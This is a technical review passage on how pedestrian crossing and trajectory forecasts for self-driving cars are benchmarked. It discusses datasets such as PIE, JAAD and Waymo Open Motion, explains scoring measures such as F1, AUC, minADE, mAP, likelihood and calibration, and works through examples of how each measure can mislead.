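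JAAD comes in two versions, and a score means little without knowing which one researchers used. The behaviour subset contains people near the road, most of whom cross. The full set adds about 2,000 people who are away from the road and don't cross (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025, *TrajFusionNet*). Most of these extra people are easy to predict correctly.

The second dataset, Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE), is larger. To build it, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) filmed six hours of continuous driving in downtown Toronto by day, in sunny or overcast weather. They labelled the 1,842 pedestrians who were close enough to the road to matter and logged the car's speed at every frame. Just over a quarter of these pedestrians crossed in front of the car.

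### Wanting to cross and crossing

PIE also has labels for intention. Rasouli and colleagues could not ask the pedestrians what they wanted, so they asked other people to guess. Viewers watched about three seconds of video, ending 1.5 to 3 s before the pedestrian crossed or the chance to cross passed, then answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip, and ten online viewers rated each one, giving 27,630 answers.

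| | Crossed in front of the car | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Viewers thought they wanted to cross** | 512 | 898 |
| **Viewers thought they didn't** | 2 | 430 |

(York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different totals, with 519 people who wanted to cross and did, and 894 who wanted to and didn't.)

A forecaster that matched the viewers' judgement perfectly and predicted a crossing for everyone who seemed to want one would identify all but two of the 514 people who crossed. But 898 of its 1,410 crossing predictions would be wrong, and it would be right about only 51% of pedestrians overall. Predicting that nobody crosses would be right about 72% of them. Many of the 898 were presumably waiting for a gap that didn't come. Others may have wanted to cross somewhere else, since, as *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) points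 out, the question wasn't limited to crossing in front of the recording car.

The viewers agreed closely with one another, and the average answers of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90. This shows that people read the same cues in the same way, but they could still be reading them wrongly. Their answers can be checked only for the 514 people who did cross, not for the 898. The viewers missed two of the 514. If they had given the same number of yeses at random, they would have missed about 120, so they certainly did better than chance.

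Rasouli and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce the viewers' judgements, and it was right 79% of the time. Because 77% of the pedestrians in PIE have the label "wants to cross", answering yes every time would do nearly as well, unless the test portion has a different mix.

### The standard test

Early papers on predicting crossings used such different tests that nobody could compare their results. Some gave the network a single frame and others ten seconds of video. Several kept scoring it after the pedestrian had stepped into the road, when the answer is obvious. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) proposed a common protocol, which most later papers follow. The network receives 16 consecutive frames, or 0.53 s of video, ending between one and two seconds before the event. The event is the moment the pedestrian starts to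 cross or, if she never does, the last frame in which she is visible.

How far ahead a model forecasts makes a large difference to its accuracy. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 90% accuracy on PIE even after hiding five of the 15 frames their network observes, but the network forecasts only the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later.

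A forecast one to two seconds ahead is still short for a car that needs 2.5 s for an emergency stop from 50 km/h. Kotseruba and colleagues considered longer forecasts impractical because people in cities are too unpredictable. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) counted 40 papers on crossing prediction, of which 14 test forecasts beyond two seconds and only seven reach four seconds.

The protocol also gives the forecaster help that a car on the road wouldn't have. Researchers choose each clip by counting back from the event, while a car must make a new forecast for everyone in view many times a second, without knowing whether an event is coming.

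### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Take 100 pedestrians, of whom 34 will cross. A forecaster flags the ones it expects to cross. Its accuracy is the share of all 100 that it gets right. Its precision is the share of flagged people who do cross, and its recall is the share of crossers whom it flags. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

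A forecaster that flags nobody is right about the 66 non-crossers, so it has an accuracy of 0.66 without using the video. If it flags six people and five of them cross, its accuracy rises to 0.70, but it has missed 29 of the 34 crossers and its F1 is only 0.25. Vinkestijn and You got nearly the same result with ViCross, a vision-language model they had retrained. When forecasting four seconds ahead on JAAD, it flagged almost nobody. Its accuracy of 0.70 was the highest of any model in that test, but its F1 was 0.26.

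F1 has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster that flags everybody as crossing gets perfect recall. If 34 in 100 pedestrians cross, its precision is 0.34 and its F1 is 0.51. TAMformer, a network from 2023, had the best F1 in the same test (0.50) but an accuracy of 0.33, so it must have flagged nearly everyone. The table shows what a forecaster can score on each dataset without knowing anything about the pedestrian. The shares of crossers in the first three rows come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022).

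| Test set | Share who cross | Accuracy from flagging nobody | F1 from flagging everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 28% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| JAAD, behaviour subset | 62% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| JAAD, full set | 19% | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| JAAD, behaviour subset, 4 s ahead | 34% | 0.66 | 0.51 |

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false alarms, avoids both problems. It is the probability that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It doesn't depend on how many people cross or on the score at which the forecaster starts flagging. In the four-second test, ViCross had an AUC of 0.48 and TAMformer 0.27, so TAMformer usually gave the non-crosser the higher score. In Kotseruba and colleagues' benchmark, a network called MultiRNN had a respectable F1 of 0.74 on JAAD's behaviour subset but an AUC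 of 0.50.

But AUC depends only on how a forecaster ranks pedestrians. A forecaster that gave every crosser a 2% chance of crossing and everyone else 1% would have a perfect AUC but be no use to a planner. A planner needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that people given a 30% chance of crossing should cross about 30% of the time. Gesnouin and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a forecaster was and how often it was right. On the full JAAD set, two forecasters had almost the same AUC, 0.70 and 0.71, but the average gap was 3 percentage points for the first and 22 for the second. Few papers on crossing prediction report this gap.

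With those cautions, current networks do well on the standard test. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.93, an F1 of 0.87 and an AUC of 0.91 on PIE, and 0.89, 0.73 and 0.86 on the full JAAD set. Much of a score on the full JAAD set comes from the bystanders, whom the behaviour subset leaves out. The network in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has an AUC of 0.85 on the full set and 0.73 on the behaviour subset.

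Even the PIE result would mean many false alarms on streets where few pedestrians cross. TrajFusionNet+ flags 88% of PIE's crossers and, judging by its precision, about 6% of the pedestrians who don't cross. If those rates held and only one pedestrian in 20 crossed, more than half of the people it flagged would not cross.

### Four seconds ahead

In a November 2026 study, Vinkestijn and You examined what pedestrians do before they start crossing. A forecast made four seconds ahead would give a car travelling at 50 km/h about enough room to stop gently.

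In PIE, pedestrians who will cross and those who won't move in much the same way four seconds before the event. At that point, 38% of crossers and 30% of non-crossers are moving towards the road, and the gap widens only in the last two seconds. Head direction differs much earlier, when 73% of crossers have their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of non-crossers. This fits older laboratory findings that people who are walking turn their head and eyes in a new direction before their body.

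How much should a turned head change a forecast? Among Vinkestijn and You's four-second test cases from PIE, 27% are crossers. Out of 1,000 such pedestrians, 270 will cross, and 197 of those have their head turned. Of the 730 who won't cross, 270 have theirs turned too. So 467 people have turned heads and 197 of them cross, which is 42%. Of the 533 whose heads aren't turned, 73 cross, which is 14%. The same sum for the other cues gives:

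| Cue, 4 s before the event | Crossers | Non-crossers | Chance of crossing if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 42% | 14% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 32% | 25% |

These chances are illustrative, not results from the study. They treat each cue alone, and the cues overlap, so multiplying the chances together would be a mistake. They also depend heavily on the starting figure of 27%, which reflects which pedestrians the York team chose to label. On a street where 5% of pedestrians cross, a turned head would raise the chance only to 9%. Still, a turned head is clearly useful evidence. A 42% chance doesn't justify hard braking, but it could justify coming off the accelerator, which would barely inconvenience passengers.

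Vinkestijn and You built a forecaster around these cues. They tile eight frames into one image, with a red box around the pedestrian, and give it to a vision-language model with a prompt that lists seven things to check: head and gaze, waiting, movement, the crossing place, the traffic light, other people, and the car's own movement. They fine-tuned the model on PIE and use the probability it assigns to "yes". They average this probability, with weights, with the output of TrEP, a 2023 network whose only inputs are the pedestrian's box in each frame and the car's speed.

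| On PIE | AUC, 4 s | F1, 4 s | AUC, 2 s | F1, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP alone | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Vision-language model alone | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

At three and four seconds, the combination is the best of the models tested, but it is only slightly better than TrEP. With 508 test cases at four seconds, a gain of 0.01 in AUC could easily be luck.

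TrEP beats a model that uses the direction the pedestrian is facing, even though TrEP's only inputs are bounding boxes and the car's speed. This is surprising because movement towards the road is such a weak predictor at four seconds.

### The recording car's speed

A likely reason is that the car's speed reveals whether the pedestrian will cross. Vinkestijn and You retrained their vision-language model with different cues in the prompt. With only the frames and the question, its AUC at two seconds was 0.64. Adding one sentence on the car's speed, such as "the ego-vehicle decelerated from 23 km/h to 18 km/h", raised the AUC to 0.87, slightly above the 0.86 with all seven cues. Removing that sentence from the full list lowered the AUC to 0.75, while removing any other cue lowered it by at most 0.03.

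Changes in a car's speed seem to be more useful than the speed itself for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested different prompts on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Stating the car's speed as a number raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. Describing how the car was moving raised it by 8, and describing how its speed had changed over a stated time raised it by 10.

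A human drove the car in all of these recordings. The driver had usually been watching the pedestrian for much longer than half a second, and could see her face, the street and the other traffic. If he thought she was about to step out, he slowed down. A network that is given the car's speed may therefore be getting the driver's forecast, which he made with better information than the network has.

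There are other explanations, and they probably all contribute:

- The pedestrian may have crossed because the car slowed.
- A red light may have stopped the car and let the pedestrian go.
- The protocol itself may create part of the link. A non-crosser's clip ends shortly before she goes out of view, often because the car has driven past her, and a car that is driving past people is not slowing for them.

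A driverless car has no human driver whose judgement the network can borrow. Suppose that human drivers slow for 80% of the people who are about to cross and 20% of the rest (these numbers are invented). If 27% of pedestrians cross, a network trained on recordings of these drivers will learn that the chance of a crossing is 60% when the car is slowing and 8% when it isn't. Both figures are right for cars with attentive drivers. But if a driverless car is holding its speed because it hasn't reacted to a pedestrian yet, the network will still forecast 8%, giving the car no reason to slow. The car's steady speed doesn't reflect any judgement about this pedestrian, so if speed was a useful cue only because it reflected the driver's judgement, the right figure is still 27%.

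If the red-light explanation dominates, this is harmless, because a driverless car stops for red lights too. If pedestrians mostly respond to the car, 8% may be a correct forecast of what she will do if the car keeps going, but the planner also needs a forecast of what she will do if it slows. Recordings from a driverless fleet wouldn't be enough to produce that second forecast, because the cars' speeds would reflect the fleet's own earlier forecasts.

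A simple precaution is to leave the speed out. When Landry and Akhloufi did this with TrajFusionNet+, its F1 on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and its AUC from 0.91 to 0.86. The lower figures are a better guide to what the network can get from the pedestrian and her surroundings. They are probably still slightly too high, because a pedestrian's box grows faster when the car is moving faster, so a network can infer some of the speed from the boxes.

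### From one dataset to the other

A car will meet pedestrians in places its training data never covered, so it matters whether a network trained on one dataset works on the other. Gesnouin and colleagues tested eleven networks this way in 2022, leaving out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't include it. All eleven scored lower when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the share of crossers. General video networks, first trained on sports clips, did about as well as networks designed for crossing prediction.

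Vinkestijn and You repeated the test with predictions further into the future. They trained each model on PIE, then tested it on JAAD's behaviour subset, using software to estimate the car's speed from the video.

| AUC | PIE, 4 s | JAAD, 4 s | JAAD, 3 s | JAAD, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| PVIM, another network that uses boxes and car speed | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
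| Their vision-language model alone | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

At three and four seconds, TrEP and PVIM do about as well as chance. Errors in the estimated speed probably aren't the cause, because TrEP does equally well on PIE with estimated and measured speeds.

The four-second JAAD test has only 59 cases, about 20 of them crossers, so a forecaster guessing at random would often score anywhere from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The fall from 0.83 to 0.47 is much too large to be luck, but the vision-language model's lead could be, and its score of 0.63 doesn't rule out guessing. Its scores stay between 0.57 and 0.66 at every horizon from one to four seconds, which is somewhat better evidence that it isn't guessing. But the same pedestrians probably appear at several horizons, so those scores may not be independent.

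The fall also can't be blamed entirely on unfamiliar streets, because the behaviour subset leaves out the easy cases, and networks do badly on it even when they have trained on it. In Kotseruba and colleagues' benchmark, networks trained on the subset had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.60 when predicting one to two seconds ahead. To separate the two causes, Vinkestijn and You would have needed a model trained on JAAD to compare against, but JAAD has too few long tracks to train one for four-second forecasts.

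Landry and Akhloufi trained on both datasets together, again without the car's speed, and TrajFusionNet+ had an F1 of 0.77 on PIE. Removing the speed had already lowered its F1 from 0.87 to 0.81, so the mixed training accounts for only about 0.04 of the loss. An older network from 2022 did far worse. On the full JAAD set it had an accuracy of 0.20 and a recall of 1.00, so it was predicting that everyone would cross.

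### Vision-language models against specialised networks

Azarmi and colleagues conclude that large vision-language models outperform most of the specialised networks. Their results support this on JAAD and on a small third dataset, but not on PIE, where GPT-4V had an accuracy of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for PIP-Net, a specialised network. On JAAD, GPT-4V had a higher accuracy than the best specialised network (0.74 against 0.70) but a lower AUC (0.67 against 0.70).

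The comparison probably also makes GPT-4V look better than it is. GPT-4V forecast only the next 16 frames, about half a second, while the scores listed for MultiRNN are identical to those in Kotseruba and colleagues' benchmark, where the network had to forecast one to two seconds ahead. The JAAD test also had only 126 cases.

GPT-4V is now an old model, so GLANCE-LT is a better guide to what the approach can do. Its vision-language model, fine-tuned on PIE, still does worse than TrEP on that dataset, where both were trained, but seems to hold up better elsewhere. This is roughly what one would expect, because the specialised network learns one dataset's geometry and its driver's habits very well, while a model trained on millions of other images has learned more generally what someone waiting to cross looks like. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave the best results on PIE, but on JAAD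 at four seconds it did worse than the vision-language model alone, because the average included TrEP's bad forecasts.

Another drawback of the larger models is the computing power they need. Vinkestijn and You's model has 32 billion parameters and ran on a data-centre graphics card, though replacing it with an eight-billion-parameter model lowered the combined F1 by no more than 0.02 at two to four seconds. Specialised networks can be much faster. The original TrajFusionNet takes 12 ms per forecast on a consumer card. Its successor scores 0.01 higher in F1 on PIE but takes 197 ms, mostly to label the parts of each image. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 m in that time.

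To fit their model on one graphics card, Vinkestijn and You also had to shrink every frame to 336 by 336 pixels, which leaves a distant pedestrian only a few pixels high. The direction of her head is most useful for forecasts made several seconds ahead, when she is furthest away and her head is hardest to see.

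## Benchmark tests: datasets and error measures for forecast paths

A forecast path is easier to check than a forecast of intention, because nobody has to judge what the road user wanted. Researchers hide the last few seconds of a recording, have a network forecast them, and measure the distance between the forecast path and the one the road user took. These tests are called open-loop because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the network's output.

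The score is a distance in metres. It depends on the quality of the network, but also on which scenes researchers include and how many guesses they allow the network for each road user. Either choice can change the score more than a better network would.

### Five datasets

| Dataset | Size | Places | Seen, then forecast | Source of the tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 1,950 pedestrians | Five scenes on campuses and pedestrian streets | 3.2 s, then 4.8 s | Overhead video |
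| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore | 2 s, then 6 s | Labelling by hand |
| INTERACTION | 16.5 hours | 11 sites in four countries | Continuous film, then 3 s | Software, from drone and traffic-camera video |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 hours | Six US cities | 1 s, then 8 s | Software that runs after the drive |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 hours | Six US cities | 5 s, then 6 s | Automatic tracking |

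ETH/UCY is very small, but Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, call it the main benchmark for forecasting pedestrians. Researchers train a network on four of its five scenes and test it on the other, repeating this until they have tested on every scene. The people in the dataset are mostly walking among other pedestrians, so a good score is weak evidence that a network can forecast someone who is deciding whether to step out in front of a car.

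The other four datasets cover road traffic. The nuScenes team recorded drives by two cars in Boston and Singapore and picked 1,000 interesting scenes of 20 s each, in which people labelled two frames per second (*nuScenes*, 2019). Hand labelling is too expensive for hundreds of hours of driving, so Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, built Waymo Open Motion with software that labels a drive once it is over. The software can use later frames to work out where a car was while a lorry hid it. On five test recordings, its errors were about the same size as those of human labellers. A forecaster in a moving car has no later frames, so it has to work from rougher tracks than the benchmark provides.

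Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) used logs from a fleet of self-driving cars for *Argoverse 2* and acknowledge that their tracks contain the usual errors of automatic tracking. So some of a network's measured error on such data comes from errors in the recorded positions.

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) instead filmed traffic from above for *INTERACTION Dataset*. Drone footage shows every vehicle that could have influenced a driver, while sensors on a car can miss some because one vehicle often hides another. However, coverage is limited because the whole dataset comes from 11 places.

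### Choosing the scenes

Vehicles usually go straight at a constant speed, as Ettinger and colleagues note, and almost any method would look good on a dataset full of such driving. All the road datasets therefore favour less routine scenes.

Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger store of Waymo's driving data for events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, and two road users crossing paths a short time apart. They then chose which road users a network must forecast, favouring those that didn't move in a straight line at constant velocity. A separate interactive test set contains only the pairs the search found. In its validation half, 77.5% of scenes pair two vehicles, 14.9% a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist, so the interactive score mostly measures how well a network forecasts drivers who are dealing with other drivers.

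Argoverse 2 gives each track points for sharp turns or braking, a complicated road layout, a crowd of other road users, an unusual type of road user, or a path that crosses the recording car's route. The track with the most points becomes the main one to forecast. *CoverNet* (2019) describes a version of nuScenes for forecasting that leaves out stationary vehicles, because they are too easy to predict.

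Zhan and colleagues chose busy places at rush hour for their dataset, including a seven-way roundabout. To count interactions, they calculated how long each of two vehicles would take to reach the point where their paths meet. If the two times ever came within 3 s of each other, the pair counted as interacting. For example, a car 20 m away at 5 m/s would arrive in 4 s and a car 12 m away at 6 m/s in 2 s, a difference of 2 s, so the pair counts. Vehicles that had to stop also counted if they waited more than 3 s. The dataset has 13,375 interacting pairs among about 40,000 vehicles.

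Near-collisions are scarce in these datasets. Zhan and colleagues judged in 2019 that two widely used sets of overhead film, NGSIM and highD, had very few and that the first Argoverse dataset had none. Their own film includes some near-collisions and one slight collision, which they suspect happened because a driver leaving a stop sign misjudged where the other car was going. Waymo's search included close approaches and hard accelerations, so it should have found some near-collisions, but Ettinger and colleagues don't say how many.

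The headline scores are averages, so a large error in a rare scene barely changes them. If one scene in 1,000 is a near-crash, and a network's forecast there is 20 m out instead of 1 m, its average error rises by only about 2 cm.

### Displacement errors and misses

Let *y*(*t*) be a road user's recorded position at step *t*, *f*(*t*) the forecast position, and *T* the last step. The two basic displacement errors are the average over the whole path and the error at its end:

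ADE = (1/*T*) × the sum of |*f*(*t*) − *y*(*t*)| over all *T* steps

FDE = |*f*(*T*) − *y*(*T*)|

A multi-future forecast has *K* paths, and the usual practice is to score only the closest:

minADE = the smallest ADE among the *K* paths

minFDE = the smallest FDE among the *K* paths

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the *K* forecast paths ends within a set distance of their true final position. In Argoverse 2, that distance is 2 m.

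Suppose a car is approaching a junction and turns right. A forecaster had given three end points:

| Forecast | Probability | Distance from the true end point |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6 | 5 m |
| Right turn | 0.3 | 0.8 m |
| Left turn | 0.1 | 9 m |

If only the most probable path counts, the error is 5 m and the forecast is a miss. If the best of the three counts, the error is 0.8 m and there is no miss. Weighting each error by its probability gives 4.1 m. All three figures are correct, but the planner had to act before anyone knew which forecast would come true, when the most probable forecast was that the car would go straight on.

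Two metres is a generous limit for pedestrians. At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers 2 m in 1.4 s, so a forecast that she will stay on the kerb can count as correct when she is standing in the road. Waymo's limits depend on speed and direction. Eight seconds ahead, the forecast for a vehicle that was moving at 40 km/h or more may be off by up to 6 m along its direction of travel and 3 m to the side. The limits shrink for slower road users, down to half for anyone at walking pace or below. The forecast for a pedestrian who starts out facing the road may therefore still be off by 3 m in that direction, about the width of a lane.

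For the same reason, pedestrians look easy to forecast when error is measured in metres. Wilson and colleagues tested a simple method that finds similar past tracks and copies what happened next. With six guesses, its predicted end points were off by 1.31 m for pedestrians and 5.87 m for cars. They caution that pedestrians are not a solved problem, since a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car, and they leave finding a better measure to others. Displacement error also ignores direction. A forecast that puts a pedestrian 1 m too far along the pavement scores the same as one that puts her 1 m too close to the traffic.

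### Extra guesses lower the error

Scoring only the closest path makes sense because each recording has one ending, and a forecaster shouldn't lose marks for correctly allowing for a left turn when the driver went right. Allowing only one forecast path would also tend to reward an average of the two turns.

But a forecaster can also do well on a best-of-*K* score by scattering its guesses. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues showed this with the constant-velocity model on ETH/UCY in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019). The model's single path for each pedestrian had an average error of 0.39 m. They made 20 copies of each path, turned each copy by a random angle (typically up to 25 degrees either way), and scored only the closest. The error fell to 0.28 m, although the copies contained no new information about where anyone was going.

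Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a pedestrian will walk in a straight line at 1.4 m/s but has no information about her direction. After 4.8 s she will be somewhere on a circle with a radius of 6.7 m. Twenty guesses spaced evenly around that circle are 2.1 m apart, so the nearest one is on average only 0.53 m from her, slightly less than the best average end-point error in Schöller and colleagues' comparison, 0.56 m. Yet a planner could not use guesses that place her in every direction. Real pedestrians change speed and turn, so this forecaster would have a larger error in practice.

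A lower minADE is better, and the score keeps falling as a network makes more guesses, whether or not the network can identify the right one. Ettinger and colleagues saw this when they let one of their networks make more guesses.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, showed that when only the guess nearest the truth is scored and there are many random guesses, the best forecast is roughly the square root of the true distribution, which is flatter. Suppose the possible positions lie along a line and a forecaster scatters *N* guesses with density *q*(*x*). The gaps between guesses near *x* are about 1/(*Nq*(*x*)) wide, so the distance from the truth to the nearest guess is proportional to 1/*q*(*x*). If the truth has density *p*(*x*), the average error is proportional to the integral of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Since *q*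 must integrate to 1, this is smallest when *q* is proportional to √*p*. If the truth is nine times as likely to be in one place as in another, the best forecast therefore puts only three times as many guesses there.

Thiede and Brahma state the result for any number of dimensions, but the same argument for positions on a flat surface gives *p* to the power of two-thirds, so the guesses should be 4.3 times as dense instead of three times. The flattening is therefore milder for real road users, but unlikely outcomes still get too many guesses. If 90% of pedestrians at a spot wait and 10% cross, and the two outcomes cover areas of equal size, the ideal forecaster would put about 19% of its guesses on crossing. A car that treated those shares as probabilities would brake for too many people.

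Some overstatement of rare events might be welcome in a safety system, but the amount here depends on a scoring formula rather than on how much harm a mistake would do. Thiede and Brahma show that raising the learned distribution to a power and rescaling it can partly undo the overstatement. They also recommend reporting the likelihood alongside the best-of-*K* error.

### Scores that use the probabilities

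Argoverse 2 ranks its entries by a Brier-weighted error, which adds a penalty to minFDE when the forecaster had little confidence in its closest path. If *p* is the probability it gave that path:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − *p*)²

In the junction example, the right turn had a probability of 0.3, so the score is 0.8 + 0.7² = 1.29. If the forecaster had given the right turn 0.9, the score would have been 0.81. The penalty can never exceed 1, so it makes a large difference to the scores of the leading networks, which are about a metre off, but very little to the score of a forecast that is 10 m off.

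The penalty also shows that early networks were poor at judging which of their guesses was best. A forecaster that gave each of its six paths the same probability would always get a penalty of (5/6)² = 0.69. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 contest, had a minFDE of 1.36 and a Brier-weighted error of 1.92 on the leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues print. Its average penalty was therefore 0.56, only a little lower than with equal probabilities.

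Waymo uses mean average precision (mAP), a measure borrowed from tests of object detection. The calculation pools the forecasts for many road users and sorts the paths by confidence, from highest to lowest. A path is a hit if it is close enough to the path the road user took. Only one path per road user can be a hit, and any others count as false alarms. At each point in the list, precision is the share of paths so far that are hits, and recall is the share of road users who have had a hit. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

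The example of the car at the junction can be extended with a cyclist who has one correct forecast path at probability 0.8 and one wrong path at 0.2. For simplicity, the 2 m limit applies to both. The sorted list starts with a hit at 0.8 (the cyclist), a false alarm at 0.6 (the car going straight on) and a hit at 0.3 (the car turning right). Precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Swapping the car's two probabilities, so that the right turn has 0.6, would put both hits first and raise the average precision to 1 without changing the minFDE.

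Waymo calculates average precision separately for eight shapes of path, including left turns, U-turns and standing still, and takes the mean (mAP). A network that never forecasts a U-turn therefore scores much lower, even though U-turns are rare. Extra guesses raised mAP only up to a point in Ettinger and colleagues' test, where it peaked at three guesses for forecasts 3 s and 5 s ahead and at six for 8 s. Waymo's contest rules, which *MotionLM* (2023) summarises, allow six weighted paths per road user. To rank forecasts made separately for each road user, Waymo uses a softer version of mAP, which ignores extra correct paths instead of counting them as false alarms.

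Like AUC, mAP depends only on how the forecaster ranks its forecasts, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present it as a measure of how well calibrated the confidence scores are.

Likelihood does depend on the probabilities themselves. The forecaster has to give a probability density over positions, for instance by putting a bell-shaped spread around each end point. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the density at the true position, and lower is better:

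NLL = −ln(Σ *p*ₖ *N*(*y*; *μ*ₖ, *σ*²))

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of path *k*, *μ*ₖ its end point, *N* the density of a two-dimensional bell curve, and *σ* its width in each direction. With a width of 1 m, the three forecasts at the junction score 3.36. A width of 0.3 m is too narrow and worsens the score to 4.19, because the true end point is now far out on the edge of the right-turn spread. A width of 3 m is too vague and gives 4.86. So unlike minFDE, likelihood penalises scattering. If the forecast had used a width of 0.3 m and left out the right turn altogether, it would have scored about 139, enough for one scene to outweigh hundreds of others.

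Scoring one moment at a time, as Thiede and Brahma suggest, makes the likelihood much easier to estimate, but it ignores whether the positions fit together as one path. Suppose half of all pedestrians at a crossing wait and half cross. A path that puts a pedestrian in the road at 2 s, back on the kerb at 3 s and in the road again at 4 s scores as well as a real crossing, since each position is likely at its own moment. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) avoids this by calculating the likelihood of the whole path, so a path must follow one future throughout to score well.

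*Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) objects that likelihood gives no credit for plausible futures that didn't occur. This is true of any single scene, but over many similar scenes the other futures do occur, and the forecaster that gave each future its true probability gets the best average score.

### Calibration

A path forecast can be badly calibrated because the probabilities of its paths are wrong, or because the spread around each path is too narrow or too wide.

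Expected calibration error measures the first kind. It groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap between confidence and results in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Gesnouin and colleagues measured the same gap for crossing forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, from 2025, reports this measure next to the usual displacement errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 800 paths a probability of 10% and 200 paths a probability of 70%. If road users follow 15% of the first group and 50% of the second, the gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. The forecaster is underrating unlikely paths and overrating likely ones. Underrating unlikely paths is more dangerous for a car, because road users will take paths it had nearly ruled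 out more often than it expects.

To check the spread, researchers can draw a region around each forecast that should contain the road user a certain share of the time. For a two-dimensional bell curve, a circle with a radius of one standard deviation should contain the true position 39% of the time, and one with a radius of two standard deviations 86%. If the larger circle contains only 60% of the true positions, the forecaster is overconfident.

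Engineers can correct a forecast's spread after training. *Control-Ready Uncertainty* sets aside 10% of its pedestrian data for this. For each moment of the forecast, it finds the factor for widening or narrowing the spread that makes the recorded paths most likely. A factor above 1 means the original spread was too narrow at that point. But the same factors apply to everyone, so they can't fix a forecaster whose spread is too narrow for people about to stop and too wide for people walking steadily.

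Calibration can matter more to a planner than a few centimetres of accuracy. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) used several forecasters to plan routes through recorded crowds from ETH/UCY. A lower ADE didn't reliably lead to better planning. Planning succeeded more often with forecasters whose spreads had become much better calibrated, though the routes were somewhat longer and slower. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

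### Two cars merging

All the measures so far can treat each road user alone. Suppose two lanes narrow to one and two cars arrive side by side. In reality one of them always yields, and each goes first half the time. A separate forecast for each car can get this exactly right, with a 50% chance of going first. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, write separate forecasts as a product of probabilities, *p*(*s*₁)*p*(*s*₂), and a joint forecast as a single distribution, *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂). The two give very different pictures of the merge:

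| Outcome | Separate forecasts multiplied | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes, car B yields | 25% | 50% |
| Car B goes, car A yields | 25% | 50% |
| Both go | 25% | Never |
| Both yield | 25% | Never |

The forecast assigns half of its total probability to outcomes that never happen, including a quarter to a crash. Each car's forecast is still perfectly calibrated, so testing each car separately can't reveal the error.

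Best-of-*K* scoring can hide a failure to predict how cars will act together. Suppose a forecaster gives two futures for a scene, one in which both cars go and one in which both yield, and that going and yielding lead to end points 12 m apart. Car A goes and car B yields. The first future is exactly right about A and the second is exactly right about B, so if each car is scored against its own best future, the minFDE is 0, even though each future is wrong about the other car's end point by 12 m.

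Joint measures close this loophole by changing the order of the calculation. If *e*(*n*, *k*) is the error for road user *n* in future *k*, and there are *N* road users:

separate minFDE = the average over *n* of the smallest *e*(*n*, *k*) among the *K* futures

joint minFDE = the smallest, among the *K* futures, of the average of *e*(*n*, *k*) over *n*

In the example, each future is right about one car and 12 m out for the other, so the joint minFDE is 6 m.

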